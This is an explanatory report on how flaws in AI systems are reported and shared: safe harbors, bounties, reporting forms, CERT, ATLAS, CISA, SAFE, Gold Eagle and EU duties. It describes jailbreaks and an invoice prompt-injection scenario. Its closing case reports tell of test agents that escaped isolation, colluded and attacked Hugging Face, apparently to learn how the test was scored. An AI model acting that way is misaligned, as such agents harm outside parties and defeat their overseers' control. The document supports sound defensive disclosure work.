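A safe harbor is a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two. Under the legal safe harbor, the company would treat the research as authorized, waive any terms that forbid it, and bring no claim under copyright or anti-hacking laws. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore any account it had closed by mistake. In return, researchers would test only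 the systems the company listed, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The legal promise protects only people who followed the rules, so someone who sold a jailbreak would get no protection. Developers may fear that it would shelter criminals who call themselves researchers, but the risk is small because a court can examine their conduct afterwards. For the same reason, Longpre and colleagues object to policies that make the company the sole judge of good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's then did.

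The objection is stronger against the technical promise. A company may have to decide within minutes whether to block a user who is asking about weapons, and a student's prompts can look exactly like a terrorist's. One proposal is for universities or a public body to vet researchers in advance and give them access codes, so that the company can trace any misuse to the institution. This would work for the doctoral student but exclude skilled hobbyists who have no institution. Companies could also accept only institutions that are friendly to them, a problem noted in the proposal.

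After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Such promises have since become common among companies whose disclosure policies mention AI. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found a safe harbor in 67% of those policies, compared with 18% of policies that did not mention AI. But most vendors' policies do not mention AI, and a safe harbor may not cover a kind of flaw that the policy excludes.

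### Finding someone who will take the report

Of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, 96 had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Companies that develop models did much better than average, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data-science platforms. Even where a channel exists, the student's report may not qualify. Piao and colleagues found large differences in what vendors' policies accept:

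| Kind of flaw | Share of policies treating it as in scope |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | 90% |
| Inputs altered for evasion | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| False statements ("hallucinations") | 17% |

The vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble conventional security problems, such as theft. They are much less willing to accept reports of harmful content, which featured in most of the real incidents that Piao and colleagues examined.

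*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic among frontier AI companies had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded them from their vulnerability programs. Google instead relies on buttons in its products that let users mark an answer as unsafe, but users cannot explain the method that produced it and get no acknowledgment.

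SpaceXAI tells people to email reports about its models. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed it a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. An earlier academic team told several companies that invisible characters could disrupt their commercial language models. According to Piao and colleagues, the team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

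Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, so he has industry contacts that the student lacks. He says companies listen but dispute how serious a flaw is and do not promise to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear liability, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue. That is plausible, but an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

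Developers reasonably worry about the volume of reports. At DEF CON in 2024, most reports failed the judges' first check even though volunteers were helping entrants. Suppose a developer receives 2,000 reports a month, each takes half an hour to check, and 2% describe an important flaw. Staff would spend 1,000 hours finding 40 flaws, or 25 hours per flaw. The load may well grow, because AI also makes reports easier to produce. At a July forum on AI tools that find software flaws, the CVE Program (2026), which assigns identifiers to publicly known flaws, noted concern that these tools were increasing the number of reports. Refusing all jailbreak reports would save the 1,000 hours but miss the 40 flaws. Developers could instead screen out many of the weak reports, using less staff time, with a form that requires the model version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a success rate.

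### Bug bounties and confidentiality

If the student's jailbreak also worked on questions about biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic might pay for it. Both run bounty programs for such jailbreaks, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers "even resolved" flaws unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. Neither agreement sets a date after which the researcher may publish, so the student might be paid for the jailbreak but unable to publish the thesis chapter about it.

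The agreements may also prevent the student from warning the other three companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements' wording is unclear on this, so the most serious jailbreaks, which work on several companies' models, may be the hardest to report to everyone affected. They accept that researchers should keep dangerous prompts and answers secret. They want agreements that let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and tell governments and other affected developers in the meantime.

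One of Anthropic's programs is more open. The company set it up to receive hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 after that model was withdrawn in June, reportedly because of a jailbreak that produced hacking help. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, report it to other companies too, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing. It would suit our student well for reporting to Anthropic, one of the four companies, if the jailbreak worked on Fable 5.

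OpenAI has a public policy for disclosing flaws it finds in other companies' software, and its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) commits the company to "integrity, cooperation, and scale". But OpenAI's agreements with people who report jailbreaks give them much less freedom to cooperate with others.

In 2025 UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered how far conventional practice could be extended to such cases. Their joint piece, *From bugs to bypasses*, suggests principles for programs that pay for ways around AI safeguards and for programs that only accept reports of them. It draws on UK AISI's experience of judging Gray Swan's agent challenge and testing frontier AI companies' safeguards. The two agencies saw the new OpenAI and Anthropic bounties as potentially useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for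 AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warned that companies without the right preparation might mishandle the reports they receive, according to Professional Security. University researchers cannot schedule their discoveries, so a permanent channel that pays nothing would probably help them more than a large prize that is open for two months.

Bounties and other channels get many flaws fixed. Mindgard's *Disclosures* lists 156 flaws that the security firm has reported to 24 vendors. By the firm's count, vendors accepted 132 and patched 98, or about 63% of those reported. These figures are encouraging, but they come from a company that advertises its skill at finding flaws, and they provide little evidence about jailbreaks. At least some of the flaws are in the conventional software that runs AI models, which engineers can patch in the usual way.

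### One flaw, several companies

A student who finds a flaw affecting four companies' models has to report it to each company on a different form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form for MITRE's ATLAS catalog has 53. Only three systems accept anonymous reports. Many forms record the model's name but not its version or how the user reached it. Developers need those details because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. The researchers also consulted 49 people at 32 organizations. People who file reports wanted short forms, while those who sort them wanted detail.

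Longpre had helped to propose a shared reporting system the year before. He and Ruth Appel summarize the proposal, a paper by 34 authors from 24 organizations, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Under the proposal, developers would adopt safe harbors and pay bounties for a wider range of flaws, including safety problems. Researchers would send a standard report, which includes how often the flaw appears, to a Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would pass the report to every affected party, from suppliers of training data to makers of apps, set the publication date, and handle requests for more time.

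A common date matters because companies work at different speeds. If each of the four has an 80% chance of fixing the flaw within 90 days, and their chances are independent, there is only a 41% chance that all four will be ready on time. Without a coordinator, the student has to decide whether to expose the slowest company's product or make everyone wait. Telling more organizations also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 5% chance of leaking the flaw, telling 12 brings the risk of a leak to about 46%. A coordinator should therefore start with those who can fix the flaw.

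FLARE-AI, which Longpre and others released as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, implements the reporting part of this plan. Users answer six required questions to produce a single machine-readable report, then choose who should receive it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more, so the system could save a good deal of work. At its release, however, it delivered reports to only a few organizations, so users would have had to send the rest themselves. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that does not commit their companies to act on the reports.

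Some output, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to produce or possess whatever the researcher's purpose, so attaching it to a report could be a crime even under a safe harbor. The FLARE-AI form starts with a question about such material and directs the user to the authorities instead of accepting it. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on handling it.

### CERT and its AI incident team

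The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the bodies linked to FLARE-AI, has since 1988 handled software flaws that affect several vendors. Its staff review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure among the affected companies. In 2023 the university's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the center, added an AI Security Incident Response Team. The team serves mainly defense and national security organizations and covers ordinary software flaws in AI systems as well as adversarial machine learning.

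In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill described what the team learned in roughly its first six months. They concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, that they occur throughout a system and not only in the model, and that established procedures could be adapted to them. Diagnosis was harder, because AI systems are complex and tools for finding their flaws were not yet good enough. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change. The two gave no count of cases, so it is hard to tell how widely these lessons apply, and a team that also handles conventional flaws might be expected to find conventional procedures useful.

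McIlvenny has since identified another weakness, saying in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who finds a problem in one model typically does not check whether other vendors have it too. CERT can check this and then issue public notes and CVE identifiers.

A CVE identifier is a serial number that vendors, customers and security tools all use to refer to the same publicly known flaw. It works well for a bug in a particular version of the software that runs a model. The student's jailbreak is a harder case because it affects four products to different degrees and is difficult to reproduce reliably. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) that AI needs its own process for disclosing flaws because many AI flaws do not fit the definition of a security vulnerability.

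In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Spring and colleagues at CERT had earlier considered what would happen if flaws in machine-learning algorithms received CVE identifiers. They thought this might connect academics who know about such flaws with people who run the affected systems. Identifiers help most when those people can act on them. An identifier for "language models follow instructions hidden in documents" would be less useful, because it would apply to almost every product and nobody could ever mark it as fixed.

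AI companies may come to play a larger part in the CVE numbering system. In April 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the system, said these companies "should be better represented", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. A common severity scale would also help, since a jailbreak that one company considers critical may seem minor to another. Anthropic has published such a scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

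### Publishing a flaw that has no full fix

Suppose all four companies have answered the student and 90 days have passed. Two have blocked the exact wording, one has retrained its filter, and one says it needs another year. Google leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty program for a similar reason, that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. UK AISI's tests give both positions some support, since some safeguards had become much harder to beat but testers still beat them all.

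Economic models of disclosure suggest that the decision to publish a flaw should depend on who could use the warning. Users at risk of prompt injection can disconnect an email account or stop an agent from making purchases while the developer works on a repair. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the people at risk can do almost nothing to protect themselves. The case for publishing on a fixed date is therefore stronger for prompt injections than for jailbreaks, even if neither is fully fixed.

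The student also has to choose how much to publish. CSET's *Securing AI* argues that disclosures of machine-learning flaws should try harder to include working attacks, because many academic ones ignore the difficulties a real attacker would face. A working jailbreak would let reviewers check the result, but anyone could copy it. The student could give the full prompts to the four companies and a trusted coordinator, and publish the success rates, the dates of each company's replies and a general description of the method. Other researchers would find the result harder to reproduce, but customers would learn which companies had responded.

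## Information-sharing bodies and their records

Companies that run AI products, and their customers, can face new attacks every week, so they need permanent channels for warning one another. Several now exist or are planned, mostly in the United States. Their founders have generally published more about the channels' purpose than about the information shared through them.

### The ATLAS catalog and its incident-sharing service

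In October 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and 11 other organizations released the Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix, which MITRE later renamed ATLAS. MITRE lists companies such as IBM, NVIDIA and Airbus among the founders, along with the University of Toronto, Cardiff University and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The catalog groups attackers' techniques by aim, such as learning about a model or getting access to it, and illustrates them with case studies. Organizations that suffer the same attack, such as a bank and a hospital, can use the catalog to report it under the same name.

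Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE said at the time that analysts would make no progress by trying to imagine every possible threat, and that the catalog would build on real incidents instead. It has only partly done so: it grew from 15 case studies in September 2022 to about 33 in late 2025, or roughly six a year, and many of them describe researchers' demonstrations rather than crimes.

Companies will not describe most attacks in public, so in October 2024 MITRE added a confidential service with more than 15 partners, mostly companies. An organization submits an incident through a website, and MITRE shares an anonymous version with a restricted group. Organizations that submit incidents can be considered for membership, which gives them a reason to contribute. MITRE's Charles Clancy had argued in 2020 that companies would share such data only through a "trustworthy, neutral party", and MITRE is a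 reasonable choice because it sells no AI products. But there is no public count of the reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much the service is used.

ATLAS has had more visible success as a vocabulary. When the US government wrote its own checklist for AI incidents, it asked companies to name the ATLAS techniques the attacker had used.

### What a company sends to CISA

That checklist is part of the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in January 2025. CISA wrote it mainly for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments, but anyone can email a report.

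Suppose a bank's AI agent reads an invoice containing hidden instructions and sends customers' account details to a stranger. The bank would report:

- how it noticed the attack, and how sure it is that somebody meant harm;
- the model's name, version and source, and the other software the agent used;
- the hidden instructions and the agent's response;
- the number of customers affected, what data they lost, and which outside systems the agent could reach;
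- what the bank has done about it, and anything it knows about the attacker.

Many of the forms in the FLARE-AI comparison collect less useful detail than this. CISA also accepts incomplete reports, which is sensible because a company may know very little during an attack.

The agency checks the report, anonymizes it and adds what it knows from other sources. It may then warn other likely victims, share ways to detect the attack, publish advice or work with others to disrupt the attacker's servers. Color labels from the Traffic Light Protocol show how widely each recipient may share the information.

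The playbook does not cover AI safety, including risks to human life and health. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon therefore seems to fall outside it, although a company could perhaps report the technique as an attack on its safeguards. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, notes that government and industry have fairly well-developed channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but no established way to share information about biological risks.

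There is no public count of the AI reports CISA has received, so the playbook's results are hard to judge. CISA has moved the press release announcing the playbook to an archive, with a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy. The agency has also lost staff and money. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat reports, said in October that CISA was sending fewer alerts (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Companies have less reason to fill in a long checklist if they doubt anyone will act on it.

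### The 2015 information-sharing law

The bank could face lawsuits or embarrassment over its report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives it protection. The act is often called CISA 2015, but it is unrelated to the powers that the agency CISA has over companies. It covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information that describes an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures" against either.

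A company that shares such information under the act's rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust suits when it shares with a competitor. It keeps trade-secret protection and legal privilege for what it shares. Regulators cannot use what it sends to the government to punish it, and others cannot obtain that information through freedom-of-information requests. The company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The act still forbids competitors to fix prices or exchange price information, which is close to the policy that Gal-Or and Ghose recommended in 2005.

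Congress wrote these definitions before chatbots were common, and they fit some AI flaws better than others. Prompt injection probably qualifies, because the act covers methods of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker. Jailbreaks are a less clear case, since the user does not break into anything. Daniel thinks the existing wording could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another model on its answers.

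The act expired at the end of September 2025 and was out of force for about six weeks. A short extension ran out early in 2026, causing a second, much briefer lapse. In February Congress renewed the act until the end of September, and the next extension runs only until December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The protections were therefore still in force at the start of December.

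A long-term renewal of the legal protections for sharing cyber threat information has support from both parties. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups urged Congress in November to renew the protections. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also want a long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

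The lapses give some idea of how much the law matters. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting. His members already had contracts and habits of working together, so they are the least likely to stop. Many AI developers are newer to this kind of exchange, and the effect on them would be harder to see because nobody records the reports that companies withhold on legal advice.

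### The AI-ISAC

Banking, health care, water and other sectors have information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which members exchange threat reports. In July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan* told the Department of Homeland Security to work with CAISI and the White House's cyber director to create one for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

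At that point the center still existed only as a "pre-decisional memo". According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Nick Andersen of CISA gave no launch date and said the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had. There is no public sign that the center has opened since.

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information-sharing center, opposes creating a separate ISAC for AI. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing, another such tool, has no ISAC of its own. It adds that existing centers already discuss AI threats, know their own sectors and exchange reports through a national council, and that the government can already send them any information it has about AI threats.

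This is a good argument about criminals who use AI, because a hospital that receives a convincing fake email needs much the same warning whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems themselves, which IT-ISAC hardly discusses. Suppose a bank, a hospital and an electricity company all use the same model, and each sees one strange failure. Each might report it to a different center as an isolated incident, while the model's developer hears nothing. The national council could connect the three reports, but only if somebody recognized them as the same problem. A small AI team within the council might be enough, and the government could set that up faster than a new organization. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, because a new center could compete with it for members.

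Hersman instead wants a "fusion center" where government and frontier AI companies would combine what they know about dangerous uses of AI. She calls the June dispute over Anthropic's models a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up rules as they went along. The fusion center would handle secret intelligence, which would be difficult to share with the broad membership of an ISAC.

Since then, a White House task force has discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. CISA has long-standing contacts in these industries, but public discussion of the task force has not included it. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could struggle without the agency.

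### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading developers made their own agreement to share information without waiting for the government. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that several of them founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed it. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws in models and safeguards, attempts to misuse or break into AI systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

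Warnings shared through the Forum reach people who can retrain a model, at companies whose models often have the same weaknesses. A member could also choose to share a jailbreak that an outside researcher reported only to that member. But the companies do not publish how often they exchange findings or what they changed as a result.

A small piece of evidence suggests that the exchange has limits. The agreement was already several months old when Gray Swan ran its late 2025 contest, yet companies did not receive the attacks on their competitors' closed models. They may have exchanged those attacks later through the Forum, but if they were sharing such things freely, they would probably have let Gray Swan send everyone the full set.

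### SAFE: learning from near misses

The Forum does not include companies that use AI models but don't develop them. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a broader proposal, a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). NVIDIA had launched the alliance in July with more than 100 members. The draft had contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

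Members would report confidentially both incidents and near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Cybersecurity Dive and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) give the proposed timetable:

1. Warn affected organizations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure.
2. Send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days.
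3. Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where security and legal constraints allow.
4. Describe the repairs within 90 days.

Members would also have to keep the evidence, including prompts, logs, the agent's permissions and the exact versions of the model and its safeguards. Believing that an agent was working in a simulation would not excuse them. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and turn them into tests and recommended settings that anyone could use.

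The strongest reason for information-sharing bodies to collect near misses is that nobody else will. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, yet other companies running similar agents need to know about it. The incident may also involve no flaw to patch, so the usual channels for reporting software flaws would miss it.

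The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes in confidence. Two features of that system would be hard to copy. NASA collects the reports but does not regulate airlines, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. SAFE has no regulator to make such a promise. A company could reasonably fear that its confidential report would be used in court, although the 2015 law might protect part of it.

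In September the Linux Foundation took over the alliance's governance from NVIDIA, which should reassure NVIDIA's competitors. SAFE was still a proposal then, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), so it has no record to judge. Its largest gap when it was announced was that the alliance did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, the two developers whose agents had prompted SAFE. It did have many of the main developers' customers, whereas the Forum had the developers themselves but few of their customers.

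### Gold Eagle: software flaws that AI finds

Gold Eagle, the US government's newest clearinghouse, deals mainly with flaws in ordinary software rather than in machine learning systems. AI models now find these software flaws faster than people can fix them. The June 2026 order from President Trump that set up government access to frontier models also created the clearinghouse, which opened in July. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Defense Department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

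Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Automated tools sort the reports, and the institute's CERT Coordination Center may then arrange a fix with the companies or volunteers responsible for the code. Gold Eagle also tries to keep participants from scanning the same software twice. Someone who found a bug in the software that runs an AI model could report it through VINCE, but a report of a jailbreak or a poisoned dataset would not belong there.

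The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritize flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported experts' doubts about the project. Alex Stamos, Corridor's security chief, said there was "no need for the government to step in" because companies were coordinating well themselves. Three private projects, Akrites, Athena and Lightwell, had started at about the same time. Others objected that the Treasury lacked experience and trusted contacts in this field. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling software flaws, warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for hackers.

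Her most important objection is that the main difficulty is repairing flaws, not finding them. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she points out that only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's public list (about 6%) had been patched. If developers can repair only a fixed number of flaws each month, reporting them faster just makes the queue longer. Some of the same critics still think Gold Eagle could help by removing duplicate reports before they reach volunteer programmers. They think it could also tell operators of power plants or hospitals which patches to install first, since the government knows more than most companies about what foreign hackers are trying to attack.

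Gold Eagle could affect the security of AI systems indirectly, because CERT also handles reports of AI flaws. Moussouris says CERT does not have enough analysts for a program of this size. If it receives thousands of ordinary bug reports without more funding, it could take longer to handle a report about a model. The clearinghouse also relies on the 2015 law's protections, as Cybersecurity Dive reported at its launch, so it would be weakened if they lapse on December 11.

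### The European Union's duty to report

The American channels described so far are voluntary, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act imposes wider duties, which take effect at different times.

Since August 2, 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Models already on sale by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to impose fines began on August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not, turns the vague phrase into deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

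| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A second duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers were due to start reporting serious incidents in August 2026. In May, however, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems, so the reporting duty has little to apply to yet. The new dates are December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other safety laws.

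Since September 11, 2026, a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This requirement could cover AI products that customers install, but it may not cover the many chatbots that run only as online services.

A legal duty covers companies that would never volunteer, which is its main advantage over SAFE. But the AI Act's duties mostly begin after serious harm has occurred, so they don't cover the near misses that SAFE is meant to collect. Reports also go to officials rather than to other companies, so a competitor with the same weakness learns of it only if the officials pass on a warning. There are no public figures yet on what companies have reported. A company facing a fine may give officials only the facts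 the law requires.

### What an empty database means

A database can contain few recorded attacks even when attacks are common. Suppose that attackers succeed against 1,000 companies' AI systems in a year. A quarter of the companies notice, half of those realize that the attackers got in through the AI system, and a fifth of those tell anyone outside. If half of these reports go to one database, it will receive 12 or 13. If companies became twice as willing to report the following year, that number would double without any change in the attacks.

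Each step loses some kinds of attack more than others. Because backdoors stay hidden until triggered, the absence of reported poisoning is especially weak evidence that none has occurred. Jailbreaks get lost at the reporting stage. Zhu and colleagues found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media. NASA similarly warns that its aviation reports show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

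Comparing two databases could give a rough estimate of how many attacks both have missed. If one held 30 attacks and the other 40, with six in common, the second would contain a fifth of the attacks in the first. If it also contained a fifth of all attacks, the total would be about 200, of which the two databases together recorded 64. Biologists use the same method to count fish. The method assumes that attacks are recorded in each database independently, but a widely reported attack is likely to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. Outsiders cannot apply it to AI attacks while the records stay confidential, but the organizations that hold them could compare lists and publish the result.

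### Who is left out

Universities helped to found ATLAS, but most of the later channels give them a smaller part. A researcher can usually send information in and can seldom see what others have sent:

| Channel | Can an academic submit a report? | Can an academic see other people's? |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS incident-sharing service | Yes | Only as an accepted member |
| CISA's playbook | Yes, by email | Only what CISA publishes |
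| Frontier Model Forum | No, members only | No |
| SAFE (proposed) | Yes, as a member | Not settled |
| Gold Eagle | Yes | Only what its organizers publish |
| EU incident reports | No, the duty is on companies | No |

Universities have their own ISAC, REN-ISAC, but it helps them protect campus networks and does not supply data for research. Small companies also have trouble taking part. A firm with ten employees that builds a service on someone else's model may use the same AI as a large bank, but it has nobody to attend an ISAC's meetings or complete a checklist with nine headings.

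Leaving academics out of information-sharing bodies affects what they study. University researchers cannot read the records that hold the best evidence of what criminals do, yet critics complain that these researchers concentrate on attacks criminals seldom use. A doctoral student deciding whether to study poisoning or prompt injection has to rely on a few dozen published cases and on what companies say at conferences.

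Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about giving academics access to their reports. Academics earn their reputations by publishing, research groups change members every year, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A company might also stop reporting if it expected a professor to identify it from the details. These are reasons not to give every university immediate access, but older records could still be released without names. NASA already does this with its aviation reports, which anyone can search.

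SAFE's plan to publish reusable tests would also help, since a student could try a defense against a realistic attack without learning which company had suffered it. But the tests would not show how often each attack occurs. Researchers would need at least yearly totals by type of attack to know which problems are worth their time.

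## Case reports: who investigated and who was told

Most reports to information-sharing bodies stay confidential, so the public learns how organizations behave after an incident mainly from a few cases that made the news. In three cases from 2026, the organizations involved published their own statements. In the first two, AI agents under test took actions against outsiders without being told to. In the third, AI models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. None is a typical case of adversarial machine learning, but many of the same companies and agencies would have to handle one.

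### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 11, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began attacking Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had noticed unusual activity but did not say when. By the time the two companies' teams were in touch, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and was already reconstructing what had happened. OpenAI said in a later report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

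OpenAI also told the maker of some software the agents had exploited. On July 28 it disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It said it was notifying the services' owners but did not name them publicly. At about the same time, Hugging Face published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face had its own evidence of what happened on its servers, so readers did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI.

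### METR's terms of access

OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the agents' actions. It also let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored.

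METR's report is unusually open about the terms of the investigation:

- **Time.** The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one.
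- **Exclusions.** The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. METR could state whether the removals affected its conclusions, and it reported no important ones beyond those noted in the text.
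- **Money.** METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigation was planned for two days, and the extra visits gave METR much better evidence. On the first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, covering most of the agents that had communicated with one another.

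METR could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not access it either. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. The records were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. METR found that the agents made errors and often described misconduct too charitably, and it could not rule out that they had lied.

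METR also admits that its relationship with OpenAI affected how it drafted and redacted the report, though its researchers stand by their conclusions. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers also took into account that a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. Declining a fee does not remove that pressure. By contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand evidence from an airline and decides for itself what to publish.

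### The questions left for a court

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's, and stated in it that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR could not check this claim because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to assess safeguards. Even if true, the claim is awkward for OpenAI, which had left those guardrails off during the test to measure the models' full hacking ability.

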